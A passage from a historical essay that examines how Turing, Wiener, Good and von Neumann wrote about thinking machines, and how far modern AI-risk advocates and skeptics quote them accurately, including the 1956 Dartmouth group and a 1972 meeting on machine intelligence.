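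Elsewhere her editing has the opposite effect. She joins "next millennium", from the BBC talk, to "we should have to expect the machines to take control", from the lecture, with the words "And then, he said". This attributes to Turing a dated prediction of machine rule that he never made.

*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, makes the strongest claim that Turing was joking. It presents him as satirizing both people who expected wonders from computers and people who expected ruin. The publisher adapted the post from a blog hosted by ETH Zürich. It shares so many quotations with Proudfoot's article, including the newspapers' phrase "degenerate serfs", that it hardly counts as an independent opinion.

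The evidence that Turing was joking is his remark to the *Times* that "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". But he was answering Jefferson, the brain surgeon who had demanded that a machine write a sonnet from feeling. Jefferson expected little from computers, so Turing was teasing a doubter.

Turing cited *Erewhon* in the lecture and spoke of the pig and the rat in the broadcast, so he cannot have used the citation to mark the remark as a joke. The post treats the two as one passage, in which he cites *Erewhon* to signal his irony and then adds the remark.

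The post's worst cut comes near its end. Oxford University Press reports that in 1951 Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", and leaves out both "but not astronomically remote" and his remark about anxiety. Turing had just contrasted the machines with pigs and rats, which nobody fears because any threat from them is millions of years off, and he used the omitted words to tell listeners that the threat from machines was different. Without those words he sounds reassuring, whereas PauseAI's cut to another of his sentences made him sound more alarming. The post then concludes that "The time to plan for either dystopia or utopia is far off", and a reader will naturally suppose that Turing would have agreed.

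### The same argument, year after year

Turing kept making much the same argument to very different people, and Gonçalves finds it in every year from 1947 to 1951. That repetition would be odd if he were only teasing.

In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. The computer's staff, he said, would divide into masters, who planned its instructions, and servants, who fed it cards. Over time the computer would take over the work of both, but the masters might refuse to give up their jobs. They might surround their work with mystery and make excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. Speaking in his own voice, Turing called this resistance to the machines by experts "a very real danger".

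His 1948 report for the same laboratory lists objections to intelligent machinery, starting with people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He wrote that this was as common among intellectual people as among others, and that "they have more to lose". Those who did admit the possibility, he said, all agreed that such rivals would be "very disagreeable". He thought the objection was "purely emotional" and did not need refuting, though building the machines would probably have some effect on it. In 1949 he told the *Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually "compete on equal terms".

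The fullest version is in the *Mind* article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where Turing (1950) called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but it affects most of us who think about the matter at all. In his account, we like to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like him to be *necessarily* superior, because then he is in no danger of losing "his commanding position". Turing did not think the argument substantial enough to refute. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

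Turing was laughing at wishful thinking here, as in the broadcast, although a skeptic might quote him as laughing at AI risk fifty years early. He did not deny that the consequences would be dreadful. People usually offer consolation for a loss that has happened or that nobody can prevent, so the joke, if anything, leaves open the possibility that man will lose his position. An advocate can't quote it as agreement either, because Turing attributed the word "dreadful" to the objector.

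The repetition is good evidence that Turing meant something. He had little reason to put a joke in a technical report to his employers, even if he could have told the same one for five years. The recurring claim is that machines may rival people in intellect and that people who live by their intellect will resent it. Machines take control of mankind only in the lecture. The nearest earlier passages are about the computer that takes over the masters' work, in 1947, and man's commanding position, in 1950. The repetition is therefore much better evidence that Turing was serious about rivalry than that he was serious about machine rule.

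### Hoping for what?

Gonçalves thinks Turing was satirizing intellectuals who guarded their power, but sincerely believed that the machines were possible. On this reading, Turing hoped the machines would turn intellectual work into ordinary mechanical work and so help spread power more evenly. In *Bernardo Gonçalves, The Turing Test Argument*, a review of the book in which Gonçalves develops his ideas, Law (2024) reports that Gonçalves treats even Turing's test for machine intelligence as a kind of "propaganda", meant to make opponents see the weaknesses in their own arguments.

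Unlike the other readings, this one explains why Turing keeps mentioning intellectuals and their jobs. It also fits the public debate he faced, in which eminent men had told newspaper readers that machines could do only what people told them to do. But if Turing was writing propaganda, his predictions are harder to use, because he may have exaggerated his confidence in them to provoke his opponents.

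The hope for a fairer society rests on much less evidence. Turing did not say in any of the passages Gonçalves quotes that machines would distribute power. Gonçalves stresses that individuals, rather than states or large companies, would own and educate the machines. His evidence is largely a joke of Turing's, recalled in Max Newman's obituary of him, in which proud owners repeat the funny thing that "My machine" said that morning, as parents do with a little boy.

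Gonçalves also reads too much into Turing's phrase "Utopian dreams". He takes it to refer to a list of human abilities that machines might acquire, including kindness and a taste for strawberries and cream, and to present them optimistically, as a utopia. In the 1950 paper, the phrase follows a different passage, about machines that observe their own behavior and change their own programs to achieve some purpose better. Turing called those "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He thought that any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream would be "idiotic".

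Two details in the 1951 talks also fit this reading badly. In the lecture Turing said the intellectuals would probably be mistaken to fear for their jobs, which is strange if he looked forward to machines demoting them, unless he was teasing again. In the broadcast he said we should feel humbled "as a species". Gonçalves thinks Turing meant the lesson mainly for intellectuals in dominant positions, but listeners could not have known that.

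Turing did express plainer hopes. Gonçalves notes that Turing ended the 1950 paper by hoping that machines would compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields". The BBC talk ends with his belief that trying to make a thinking machine would greatly help us find out how we think. Both are hopes for his research, and neither requires machines to rule anyone.

### What people thought at the time

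His contemporaries also disagreed about how serious he was. After the remark about sonnets, the *British Medical Journal* assured its readers that "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, took it seriously and wrote to the *Times*, urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's program. He warned that even materialists would have to guard themselves against hostile machines, "like Butler's Erewhonians". Critics had thus already used Butler against Turing in 1949, which may be part of the reason he ended his lecture with *Erewhon*. Newman tried to calm the dispute with a letter to the *Journal* that reduced the question to whether a machine could imitate anything that deserved the name of thought.

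The BBC talk had a small audience for radio. Jones cites an estimate of around 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast in 1949. Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher who later became a leading theorist of programming, wrote to Turing after hearing the talk. He called it "Most stimulating" and used the rest of his four-page letter to discuss the idea that making a computer think would be like teaching.

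The only review that Jones could find was by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, not "because it frightens me". In a small slip, he attributed the question of where we would be if machines could think to the "many people" who dislike the idea, rather than to Turing. So at least one listener in 1951 thought that Turing was voicing other people's unease. Armstrong admitted that he had trouble following the talk, and the typescript allows his interpretation but does not require it, since Turing went on to use "we" and "us" when he spoke of the danger.

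Denis Williams, who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, remembered him as someone who liked to work out fantastic schemes in mock-serious detail, but for whom everything had to ring true. Williams wrote that Turing's "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". If so, Turing may have believed what he wrote even where it is funny.

### Prediction, attitude and recommendation

Turing believed that machines would rival human thought. He told the readers of *Mind* that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs", and that conjectures do no harm as long as the writer makes clear which claims are conjectures. The accuracy of his dated forecasts affects how far to trust him, not what he meant. He also thought it quite possible that machines would surpass us. In one lecture he concluded, from premises he mostly believed, that they would take control, but he did not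 argue for that step and his reference was a comic novel. It is fair to say that he expected this if machine thinking succeeded, though nobody can say how firmly.

Turing found human vanity about the intellect funny, and he thought anxiety about thinking machines was natural enough to deserve an honest answer. There is little sign in either talk that he was frightened himself. An advocate can say that he refused to comfort people who were uneasy about such machines, but the texts don't support the claim that he was sounding an alarm or that he thought the unease silly.

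Turing recommended nothing that a campaign for a halt could use. His practical proposals were about how to build and teach the machines, and he mentioned switching off the power only in a hypothetical about human pride. The only thing he hoped people would not put great effort into was giving machines distinctively human but non-intellectual features, such as the shape of the human body. He thought the results would have "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". He also didn't advise anyone to put off thinking about the danger, though readers of the Oxford post might suppose he did.

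Archival work could still change some of this. King's College, Cambridge, keeps two versions of the lecture together in Turing's papers and a further typescript of his elsewhere in the collection. Putting them in order would show whether he added or removed the line about trying to understand the machines, and so whether he was sharpening the joke or softening it. For the May broadcast, the college has the script with Turing's handwritten notes, and the BBC has a transcript its clerks made from the recording. Any difference between the two would show what he changed when he spoke. Jones reports that no sound recording of the series survives, and The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics blog, describes an exhibition that had no broadcast extracts of Turing to play.

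The most useful find would be a record of the discussion that followed Turing's lecture. Copeland's introduction to the lecture lists Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton among the panel's regulars. Newman and Hilton had both worked with Turing, and either was well placed to ask whether he meant the part about machines taking control. If the BBC kept a transcript, Turing's answer may be in it.

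## What Wiener, Good and von Neumann were worried about

Wiener published his views on machines from 1948 until his death in 1964. Good wrote several papers on the subject, and a private note in which he doubted the first sentence of the most famous one. Von Neumann wrote an essay on the dangers of technology, but advocates usually quote a remark that a friend remembered him making.

Of the three, Wiener's full text best supports how advocates use it. Good comes second because the paper they quote begins by urging people to build the machine soon, and von Neumann is far behind both.

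### The condition in Wiener's sentence

Advocates quote the end of a long sentence in Wiener's 1960 article, which says that people had better be sure the machine has the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener said this only about the case where people use a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere" after starting it, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to step in before it finishes.

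In Wiener's warning, people can't interfere because the machine has finished the job before its owners know that something is wrong. Short versions often drop this reason, and readers may then wrongly suppose that the machine is stopping them, as it does in Russell's argument about the off switch. Wiener's example was the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and is about to drown when his master comes home. A spell for stopping the broom existed, but Wiener pointed out that the boy could have drowned while looking it up in his master's books.

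The condition also means that someone who doubts he has described his purpose correctly can choose to build a machine he can interrupt. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), said that he would "very much hate to ride" in the first trial of a car controlled by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over. An advocate who quotes only the demand for the right purpose leaves out this choice and makes it sound as if Wiener thought everything depended on perfect instructions.

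Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. In 1960 he thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button, and he suspected that simpler automata were already in use. Samuel's checkers program learned from the record of past games. Wiener argued that nobody could train a machine for nuclear war that way, because enough experience to teach it "would probably see humanity already wiped out". The weapons would also change faster than anyone could gather the experience. The designers would have to use war games, and the machine would learn to pursue victory as the rules defined it. In 1964 he added that it would do so even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had written survival into the definition of victory.

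An advocate today would recognize this as a system trained on a proxy for what people want and then used where the difference between the two matters. The cases share more than a word like "control", because the error arises at the same point and causes harm in the same way. This resemblance is the advocates' best answer to the charge of anachronism.

Wiener did not assume the machine was more intelligent than its owners, though. He expected that "for a long time at least" the brain would be better than any machine at some level of thinking, even if that level kept moving upward. People would lose track of the machine because, he wrote, the designer and the operator stop understanding many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions once they automate a decision.

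After the famous sentence, Wiener turned from machines to science. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better, and ended by asking readers to use their full imagination to examine where those powers might lead. This is the closest the article comes to a recommendation. Someone who wants AI developed more slowly can fairly quote this passage, and it would be more useful to PauseAI than anything Turing wrote. But Wiener was talking about science in general and did not propose that anyone stop. In *God and Golem* he called the study of automata a legitimate kind of human curiosity, and said that setting fixed bounds to curiosity stultifies human intelligence.

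### How Wiener's worry changed

Samuel believed that Wiener had been level-headed in the early 1950s and had become almost paranoid by 1960. Samuel could not have read the newspaper article that Wiener drafted in 1949. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) published excerpts from it for the first time, after an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, came across the typescript at MIT in December 2012. The *New York Times* had asked Wiener to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Its Sunday editor disliked the first draft, and Wiener sent a second. The paper then asked him to send the first again while he was in Mexico, and he gave up.

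Much of the draft is about work. Wiener thought the new machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until he was "not worth hiring at any price". But the excerpts Markoff chose also contain the main ideas of the 1960 article. Wiener wrote that machines will do "what we ask them to do", not what we ought to have asked, and he illustrated this with the story of the monkey's paw. He then made a more alarming claim about machines that learn, writing that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance" and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. He ended by saying that people could be humble and live well with the help of machines, or "be arrogant and die".

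The monkey's paw is dangerous because it obeys too literally, and the genie because it does not obey at all. Wiener moved between these two fears for the next fifteen years, so a reader who knows only one text will miss one of them.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) focused mainly on what people would do to each other with machines. According to the physicist Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, the first edition described the book as a protest against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", so workers who competed with it would have to accept the terms of slave labor. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He roughly estimated that the machines would take ten to twenty years to become established,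 or less than five if a new war made labor scarce.

Wiener was somewhat more hopeful in the revised edition of 1954, because at two large meetings he had found many business managers aware of the social dangers. Heims suggests that the book was also milder because the United States was hunting for communists at the time, and a publisher might well have preferred to emphasize something other than the exploitation of technology for profit.

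The same edition contains the best passage for a skeptic to quote. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict how whole populations behave and work out the state's best move. Wiener replied that such a machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he thought, was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to gain more control over everyone else. This passage supports present-day worries about surveillance or propaganda better than it supports an advocate's case, since humans stay firmly in charge of the machine.

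But he qualified the reassurance almost at once, writing that the machine's weakness saves us "so far" from its domination because it cannot "yet" take account of the range of human possibilities. Pinker ended his essay with a remark Wiener made a little later, that the danger lies in what man makes of the machine. Pinker used it against fears of machine rule, but Wiener was restating such a fear. He continued the sentence, in words Pinker did not mention, by saying that he was "really underlining the warning of Samuel Butler", whose machines conquer mankind by using people as their organs. Wiener then told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time understood how automata behave.

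Wiener also explained in that edition how a learning machine might go wrong. He distinguished constraints, the features of its behavior that designers fix permanently, from preferences, which the machine may depart from. If the designers do not make the rules of chess constraints, the machine "may change without notice" from playing chess to doing a completely different task. He compared a machine that could not learn to the monkey's paw, because it would be completely literal-minded, and a machine that learned to the genie, because it would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided or in a way they could accept.

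Wiener was calmest in "The Future of Automatic Machinery", the paper of about 1952 on which Samuel later commented. In the passage that Samuel copied out, Wiener wrote that a machine stands "at a much lower level of organization and complexity" than a human being. He concluded that its dangers are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. He thought the machine age could be one of the great periods of human prosperity, provided people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production".

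According to Samuel, Wiener was complacent because he believed that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel wrote in 1981 that computers had since become far more complex, "but the conclusion is still valid". It may be, but Samuel could no longer support it with Wiener's reason and needed his own, that a machine has no will however complex it is.

Wiener's reason had started to weaken by 1960, partly because of Samuel's checkers program. In 1954 Wiener had written that the time was "not yet ripe" for designing a chess machine that learned, though it was probably not far off. Six years later he could describe Samuel's program, which had learned to beat Samuel himself. Wiener did not say that the program had changed his mind, but it is the most important new evidence in his 1960 article, and it concerns the ability he had thought machines would be slow to acquire. Samuel attributed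 the change in Wiener's views to an obsession, but the program partly explains it.

In 1964 Wiener combined the two dangers differently. He now expected learning machines to be literal-minded too, and to grant "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The rebellious genie is still in the book, but he no longer used it to explain how learning machines behave. This view is closer to what Russell and other advocates argue, because it does not require a machine to have wishes of its own. Wiener wrote that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to, which states their case better than his famous sentence from 1960.

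Wiener was still concerned with human motives in *God and Golem*, which contains a long attack on "gadget worshipers", people in power who admire machines because machines never talk back. He suspected that many of them also wanted to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving the decision to a device that looked objective. He compared them to officers who mix blank cartridges with the live ones given to a firing squad, and predicted that whoever pushed the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

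In another passage of that book, which advocates might be tempted to quote, Wiener mentions a "remote but terminal" danger involving the extermination of the human race, but he does not say that machines would cause it. The extermination is an example, introduced by "if", in a discussion of fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He argues that such devices work against a danger that people already understand but are of little use against one that nobody has recognized. Two pages later, he calls overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment".

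Wiener also made the practical suggestion that people should work inside automatic systems instead of waiting at the end to approve the result. In machine translation, a human expert would choose among alternative versions of each sentence, and a diagnostic machine would help a doctor without completing the diagnosis.

Wiener feared that people would give fast machines badly chosen goals, above all in war, and would not notice the mistake until it was too late. He feared just as much that employers and governments would use machines against other people. Advocates can fairly cite him for the first fear, since he published it himself, explained how the harm would come about and kept returning to it. But they cannot cite him as saying that a superhuman machine will probably destroy humanity, or that research should stop.

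### Good's proviso and his opening sentence

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with a sentence at odds with calls for a halt to AI development: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess about its successors, because ultraintelligent machines would design them. Most of the paper is about how groups of brain cells might store information and meaning, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up only about four of its fifty-odd pages.

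In a widely quoted passage, Good said that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and added the proviso that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Good thus credited novelists with noticing the problem first, although advocates cite him to show that the worry has a scientific origin.

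Good's proviso assumes part of what it is supposed to secure. If people build the machine and cannot control it, they need at least one more invention, a way to control something more intelligent than they are. Good's solution was to ask the machine. But people may not be able to tell its good advice from a trick, so the advice is useful only if the machine is already fairly docile. Good did not explain, in the sentence containing the proviso, how to make a machine docile. He had come closer to an answer in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he said that people should give the machines the aim of serving them. Even there, he wrote that the choice between Utopia and extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

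Optimists have an obvious reason to leave out the proviso. An online collection of Good's sayings prints his opening sentence about survival, then the passage on the intelligence explosion, and puts a full stop after "ever make" with no sign that anything is missing. A reader of that page would take Good for an enthusiast who saw no difficulty. The filmmaker James Barrat complained of this habit in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). In an excerpt titled *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he wrote that people who quote Good almost always leave out both the proviso and the opening sentence.

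Barrat restored both, but his titles change Good's meaning in another way. Good wrote that people would not *need* to invent anything more, because the machine would do it for them. "The last thing we ever invent" suggests there may be nobody left to invent things. Good had considered that possibility in 1959, but he didn't express it in this sentence.

Good did not explain in the opening sentence what threatened human survival. Barrat thinks it was the accumulation of problems such as the arms race and pollution, and he lists the Cuban missile crisis, the murder of President Kennedy and the fighting in Southeast Asia as the background. The dates fit only part of the list. In a note on the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good says that he based it on talks of October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died. The missile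 crisis fits better, because it happened in the same month as the first talk.

Good expected the machines to cause problems, mostly ordinary ones. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) mentioned overpopulation, after machines had helped eliminate disease, and unemployment, after they had designed efficient robots. He thought they would have to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had created. In the 1965 paper, he wrote that they might also solve the problems created by "microbes and men", and that people would fear, respect and "perhaps even" love them.

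Good was playful, and passages like these might make him seem a whimsical optimist. His license plate read "007 IJG", and he ended the opening passage of the 1965 paper with the prediction that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image". The joke combines the god who rescues characters at the end of a Greek play with the creation of Adam.

Good wrote that his remarks might appear "fanciful" to some readers but that they seemed real and urgent to him. When the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method, Good replied that for about double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. His expectations in 1965 seem to have been hopeful on the whole, but he was serious about the stakes, since he thought human survival depended on the invention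 of such a machine.

### The note of 1998

Good changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, near the end of his life. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

In the note, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" His reason was that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he thought "we are lemmings".

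The note gives advocates a strong quotation from a pioneer, but it needs careful handling. Good wrote "suspects", which is weaker than a forecast. His reason was rivalry between countries, which adds nothing to the argument about intelligent machines. He also thought that people could not prevent the outcome, so a campaigner who quotes him in support of a halt has to explain why he was wrong about that.

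Barrat is also the only person known to have published the passage, and he is not always careful with facts. In the same excerpt, he places Frank Rosenblatt at MIT, though Rosenblatt built the Perceptron at Cornell, and gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916. These errors are a reason for someone to publish the whole note, though they give no reason to think that Barrat invented or misquoted it. As a written document, the note is still better evidence than a remembered conversation.

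Barrat calls the note a U-turn, because he had always classed Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The change looks smaller in light of Good's other writings. He had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1970 he warned that people would have to watch the machine's motivation. He changed his mind about which outcome to expect, and perhaps about how much to trust governments. It would still be an anachronism to read the 1965 paper as a warning of extinction because Good suspected extinction in 1998.

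Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could save humanity or destroy it. In 1965 he wanted people to build one early, but in old age he suspected it would destroy them. Advocates who only want to explain the intelligence explosion can quote his famous passage without difficulty, since nobody stated the idea more clearly. But those who quote it to urge caution are using an argument for building the machine early, so Good comes second to Wiener. The gap would nearly close if advocates quoted his 1959 and 1970 papers instead.

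### What von Neumann feared

The von Neumann quotation comes from Ulam's 1958 recollection of a conversation with him about technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching" a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Short versions tend to omit "the appearance", which turns an impression of where things were heading into a prediction. They also omit the changes in the way people live, so technology alone seems to bring about the break.

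Just before this, Ulam had described a more personal worry of von Neumann's, that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Human affairs as we know them could also end that way, with everyone alive but uninterested in mathematics. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but nothing around the famous one suggests that von Neumann had a machine in mind.

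Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cautioned as early as 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought progress without it would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His caveat deserves more weight than a skeptic's would, because he did more than anyone to popularize "singularity" as the name for the moment when machines surpass people, and so had every reason to claim von Neumann as a forerunner. Writers who take the quotation from Vinge but leave out the caveat are less accurate than their source.

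Three years before Ulam's article, von Neumann described what he feared in "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in June 1955. He argued that the world had become "undersized and underorganized" for what people could now do. During the industrial revolution, countries could absorb new technology by spreading it over more territory. By the middle of the twentieth century, the most powerful techniques reached across continents, but the planet had stayed the same size and its nations were still organized on a small scale.

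The clearest case was nuclear weapons, which left countries too little distance and time to respond to one another. Von Neumann was at least as interested in the weather. He expected people to learn to change the climate deliberately, for instance by darkening polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight, and he noted that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world. A country that altered its own climate would alter its neighbors' too, and he thought this could bind nations together, or set them against each other, more thoroughly than the bomb had. He described automation in the essay as one of several fast-growing technologies, and he valued computers for their help with control and calculation but did not suggest that they might take over.

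The essay is awkward for anyone who quotes von Neumann in support of a halt. He considered prohibiting dangerous technologies but rejected this because useful and harmful applications grow out of the same science and nobody can separate them in advance. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote. People would have to rely on day-to-day judgment and new political arrangements, and he offered no complete plan for either. Andreessen, who listed von Neumann among his patron saints, could have quoted the line about progress, but he would have had to address the essay's title, which asks whether humanity will survive.

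Von Neumann made three remarks, for different purposes, that sound like a theory of runaway AI when put together. In his 1949 lectures on automata, he said that the building of automata by automata could become explosive, but he was describing a logical threshold and expressed no fear of it. His 1955 essay asked whether people could survive their technology because he was afraid of what governments would do with bombs and weather. At some unknown date, he also talked to Ulam about a singularity. Anyone who combines these remarks into a warning about AI repeats the mistake of the commentators Skinner criticized, who joined Marsilius's separate remarks into a doctrine he never held.

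## Whether the four were typical of their field and independent of one another

Without von Neumann, advocates have Turing, Wiener and Good, and even a perfect quotation from each shows only what three people thought. Advocates often claim more. Alexander wrote that AI researchers had been instrumental in raising the issue "from the very beginning", and the *International AI Safety Report* traces the concern to the earliest days of computer science. A reader who takes these claims as a description of the field needs to know how many of its members were worried, and whether they thought of the danger independently or got the idea from one another.

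### Quotations without a total

Suppose a field has 60 prominent figures, and 5 of them at some time wrote an alarming sentence about machines. A campaigner who wants four such quotations can find them. If 50 of the 60 had written one, the campaigner's page of four quotations would look much the same, even though the worry would have been nearly universal rather than rare. From either page, a reader can conclude only that at least 4 of the 60 wrote something alarming.

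A reader could learn a great deal about the field from four quotations if the names had been drawn at random, but learns almost nothing from hand-picked ones. If only 5 of the 60 were worried, the chance that four people drawn at random would all be worried is about 1 in 98,000. If 50 were worried, it is nearly 1 in 2. A skeptic's page quoting Samuel has the same defect as the hand-picked four. People who wrote nothing alarming are hard to classify, since some may have considered the danger and dismissed it, while others may have worried in private or never thought about it.

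Longer lists don't solve the problem. lukeprog's timeline includes only "significant novel ideas and arguments" about AI as a possible catastrophe, so it leaves out researchers who heard such ideas and were unconcerned. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) in *The Era of Global Risk*, discusses only four earlier thinkers before it reaches Vinge's 1993 essay: Turing, Good, von Neumann and Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974. Vinge himself did not think the idea had been common, and wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that in the 1950s "there were very few who saw it".

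### The men of 1956

Bostrom (2014) went further in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the pioneers of AI "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI", as though imagining a machine equal to a person had exhausted their ability to speculate, and that they gave "no lip service" to any concern about safety. Bostrom wants readers to take AI risk seriously, and pioneers who shared his concern would have helped his case. But an author warning of a danger may also like to find that everyone has neglected it.

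His remark and the claim that the worry was there from the start are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) lists the ten official participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many regard as the beginning of AI as a field. They were John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Arthur Samuel, Herbert Gelernter, Trenchard More, Nathaniel Rochester, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. Turing, Wiener, Good and von Neumann are not on the list. The skeptics' favorite pioneer is, and Minsky is the only participant whom Russell counts among the worried.

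The Dartmouth group also asked different questions from Wiener. Cybernetics was about control, so a cybernetician naturally asked what happens when control fails. The Dartmouth proposal, which Bostrom quotes, was about what machines could be made to do, and it included making them "improve themselves" among the aims for a summer's work. McCarthy later called the following years the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era, because researchers kept building programs to refute claims that no machine could ever do some particular thing. Researchers trying to prove that a machine could do algebra at all had little reason to stress that machines might one day do too much.

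Disbelief was the usual attitude they met. Good (1962) recalled that when Turing's 1950 paper appeared, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Paul Armer, a computing manager at the RAND Corporation, set out to change such views in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", written around 1960 and published in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. He went through the arguments against machine intelligence, answered some of them, and asked doubters to tolerate the research. His article is good evidence of what the field's leaders had to argue about, but despite its title it isn't a survey of opinion, so it can't show how many people held each view.

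### What the AI researchers wrote

Bostrom's claim that the AI pioneers did not imagine superhuman machines looks too strong. In their 1958 paper "Heuristic Problem Solving", Simon and Newell said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped them in intellectual power and speed. McCarthy began his 1973 memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* by claiming that machines will ultimately do any intellectual task humans can, but faster and more reliably.

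Minsky went into more detail in an article that Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints in part. He argued that a program with a model of its own workings could start improving itself, though he wrote that present programs were "not quite smart enough". In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he rejected the idea that machines might almost catch up with people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control" of them, and even whether they would want to. This is at most a very indirect warning, because Minsky's main point was that the presence of superior minds would utterly change what people do and hope for, and he did not ask anyone to prepare.

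At least four of the ten men at Dartmouth wrote about machines that would surpass people. A claim qualified by "mostly" can still be true with four exceptions out of ten, but these four were the leaders of the field.

Bostrom was closer to the truth about safety. His phrase "no lip service" is unfair to Minsky, who wrote half a sentence on control, but none of these texts proposes a precaution. Claude Shannon, who signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy, was disturbed by Butler's machines, but he did not call for any precautions in his remark about them.

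Minsky also wrote a sentence that could be mistaken for a warning that machines would take over. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) quotes him as saying in 1961 that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence, and "quite possibly" dominate, a coming era. A technology can dominate an era without ruling over people, as railways did.

### Five days on Lake Como

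AI researchers did once meet to discuss the dangers of their own work. From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como as guests of the Rockefeller Foundation. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, organized the meeting, which Powell reconstructs from archives. Michie first wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and his early plans mentioned unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. By 1972 "implications" had replaced "responsibility" in the title, and the agenda also covered benefits.

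Cordell Green, a computer scientist from Stanford, wrote up the risks they identified. The list includes "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and city networks that disregard human values, both of which come close to AI risk. It also includes "aids for political megalomaniacs", new means of detection and coercion, and cut-throat international competition. In these cases, the danger comes from people who fully control their machines.

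The group could name these dangers but wanted to do very little about them. It jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it committed nobody to further work. McCarthy reportedly thought it "too early to speculate". Powell takes that phrase from a book by Margaret Boden, who also wrote that McCarthy refused to attend, but Powell shows that he was there. The phrase may still be fair to him, since in the speech he planned for the meeting he argued that AI itself would help people understand the consequences of different policies.

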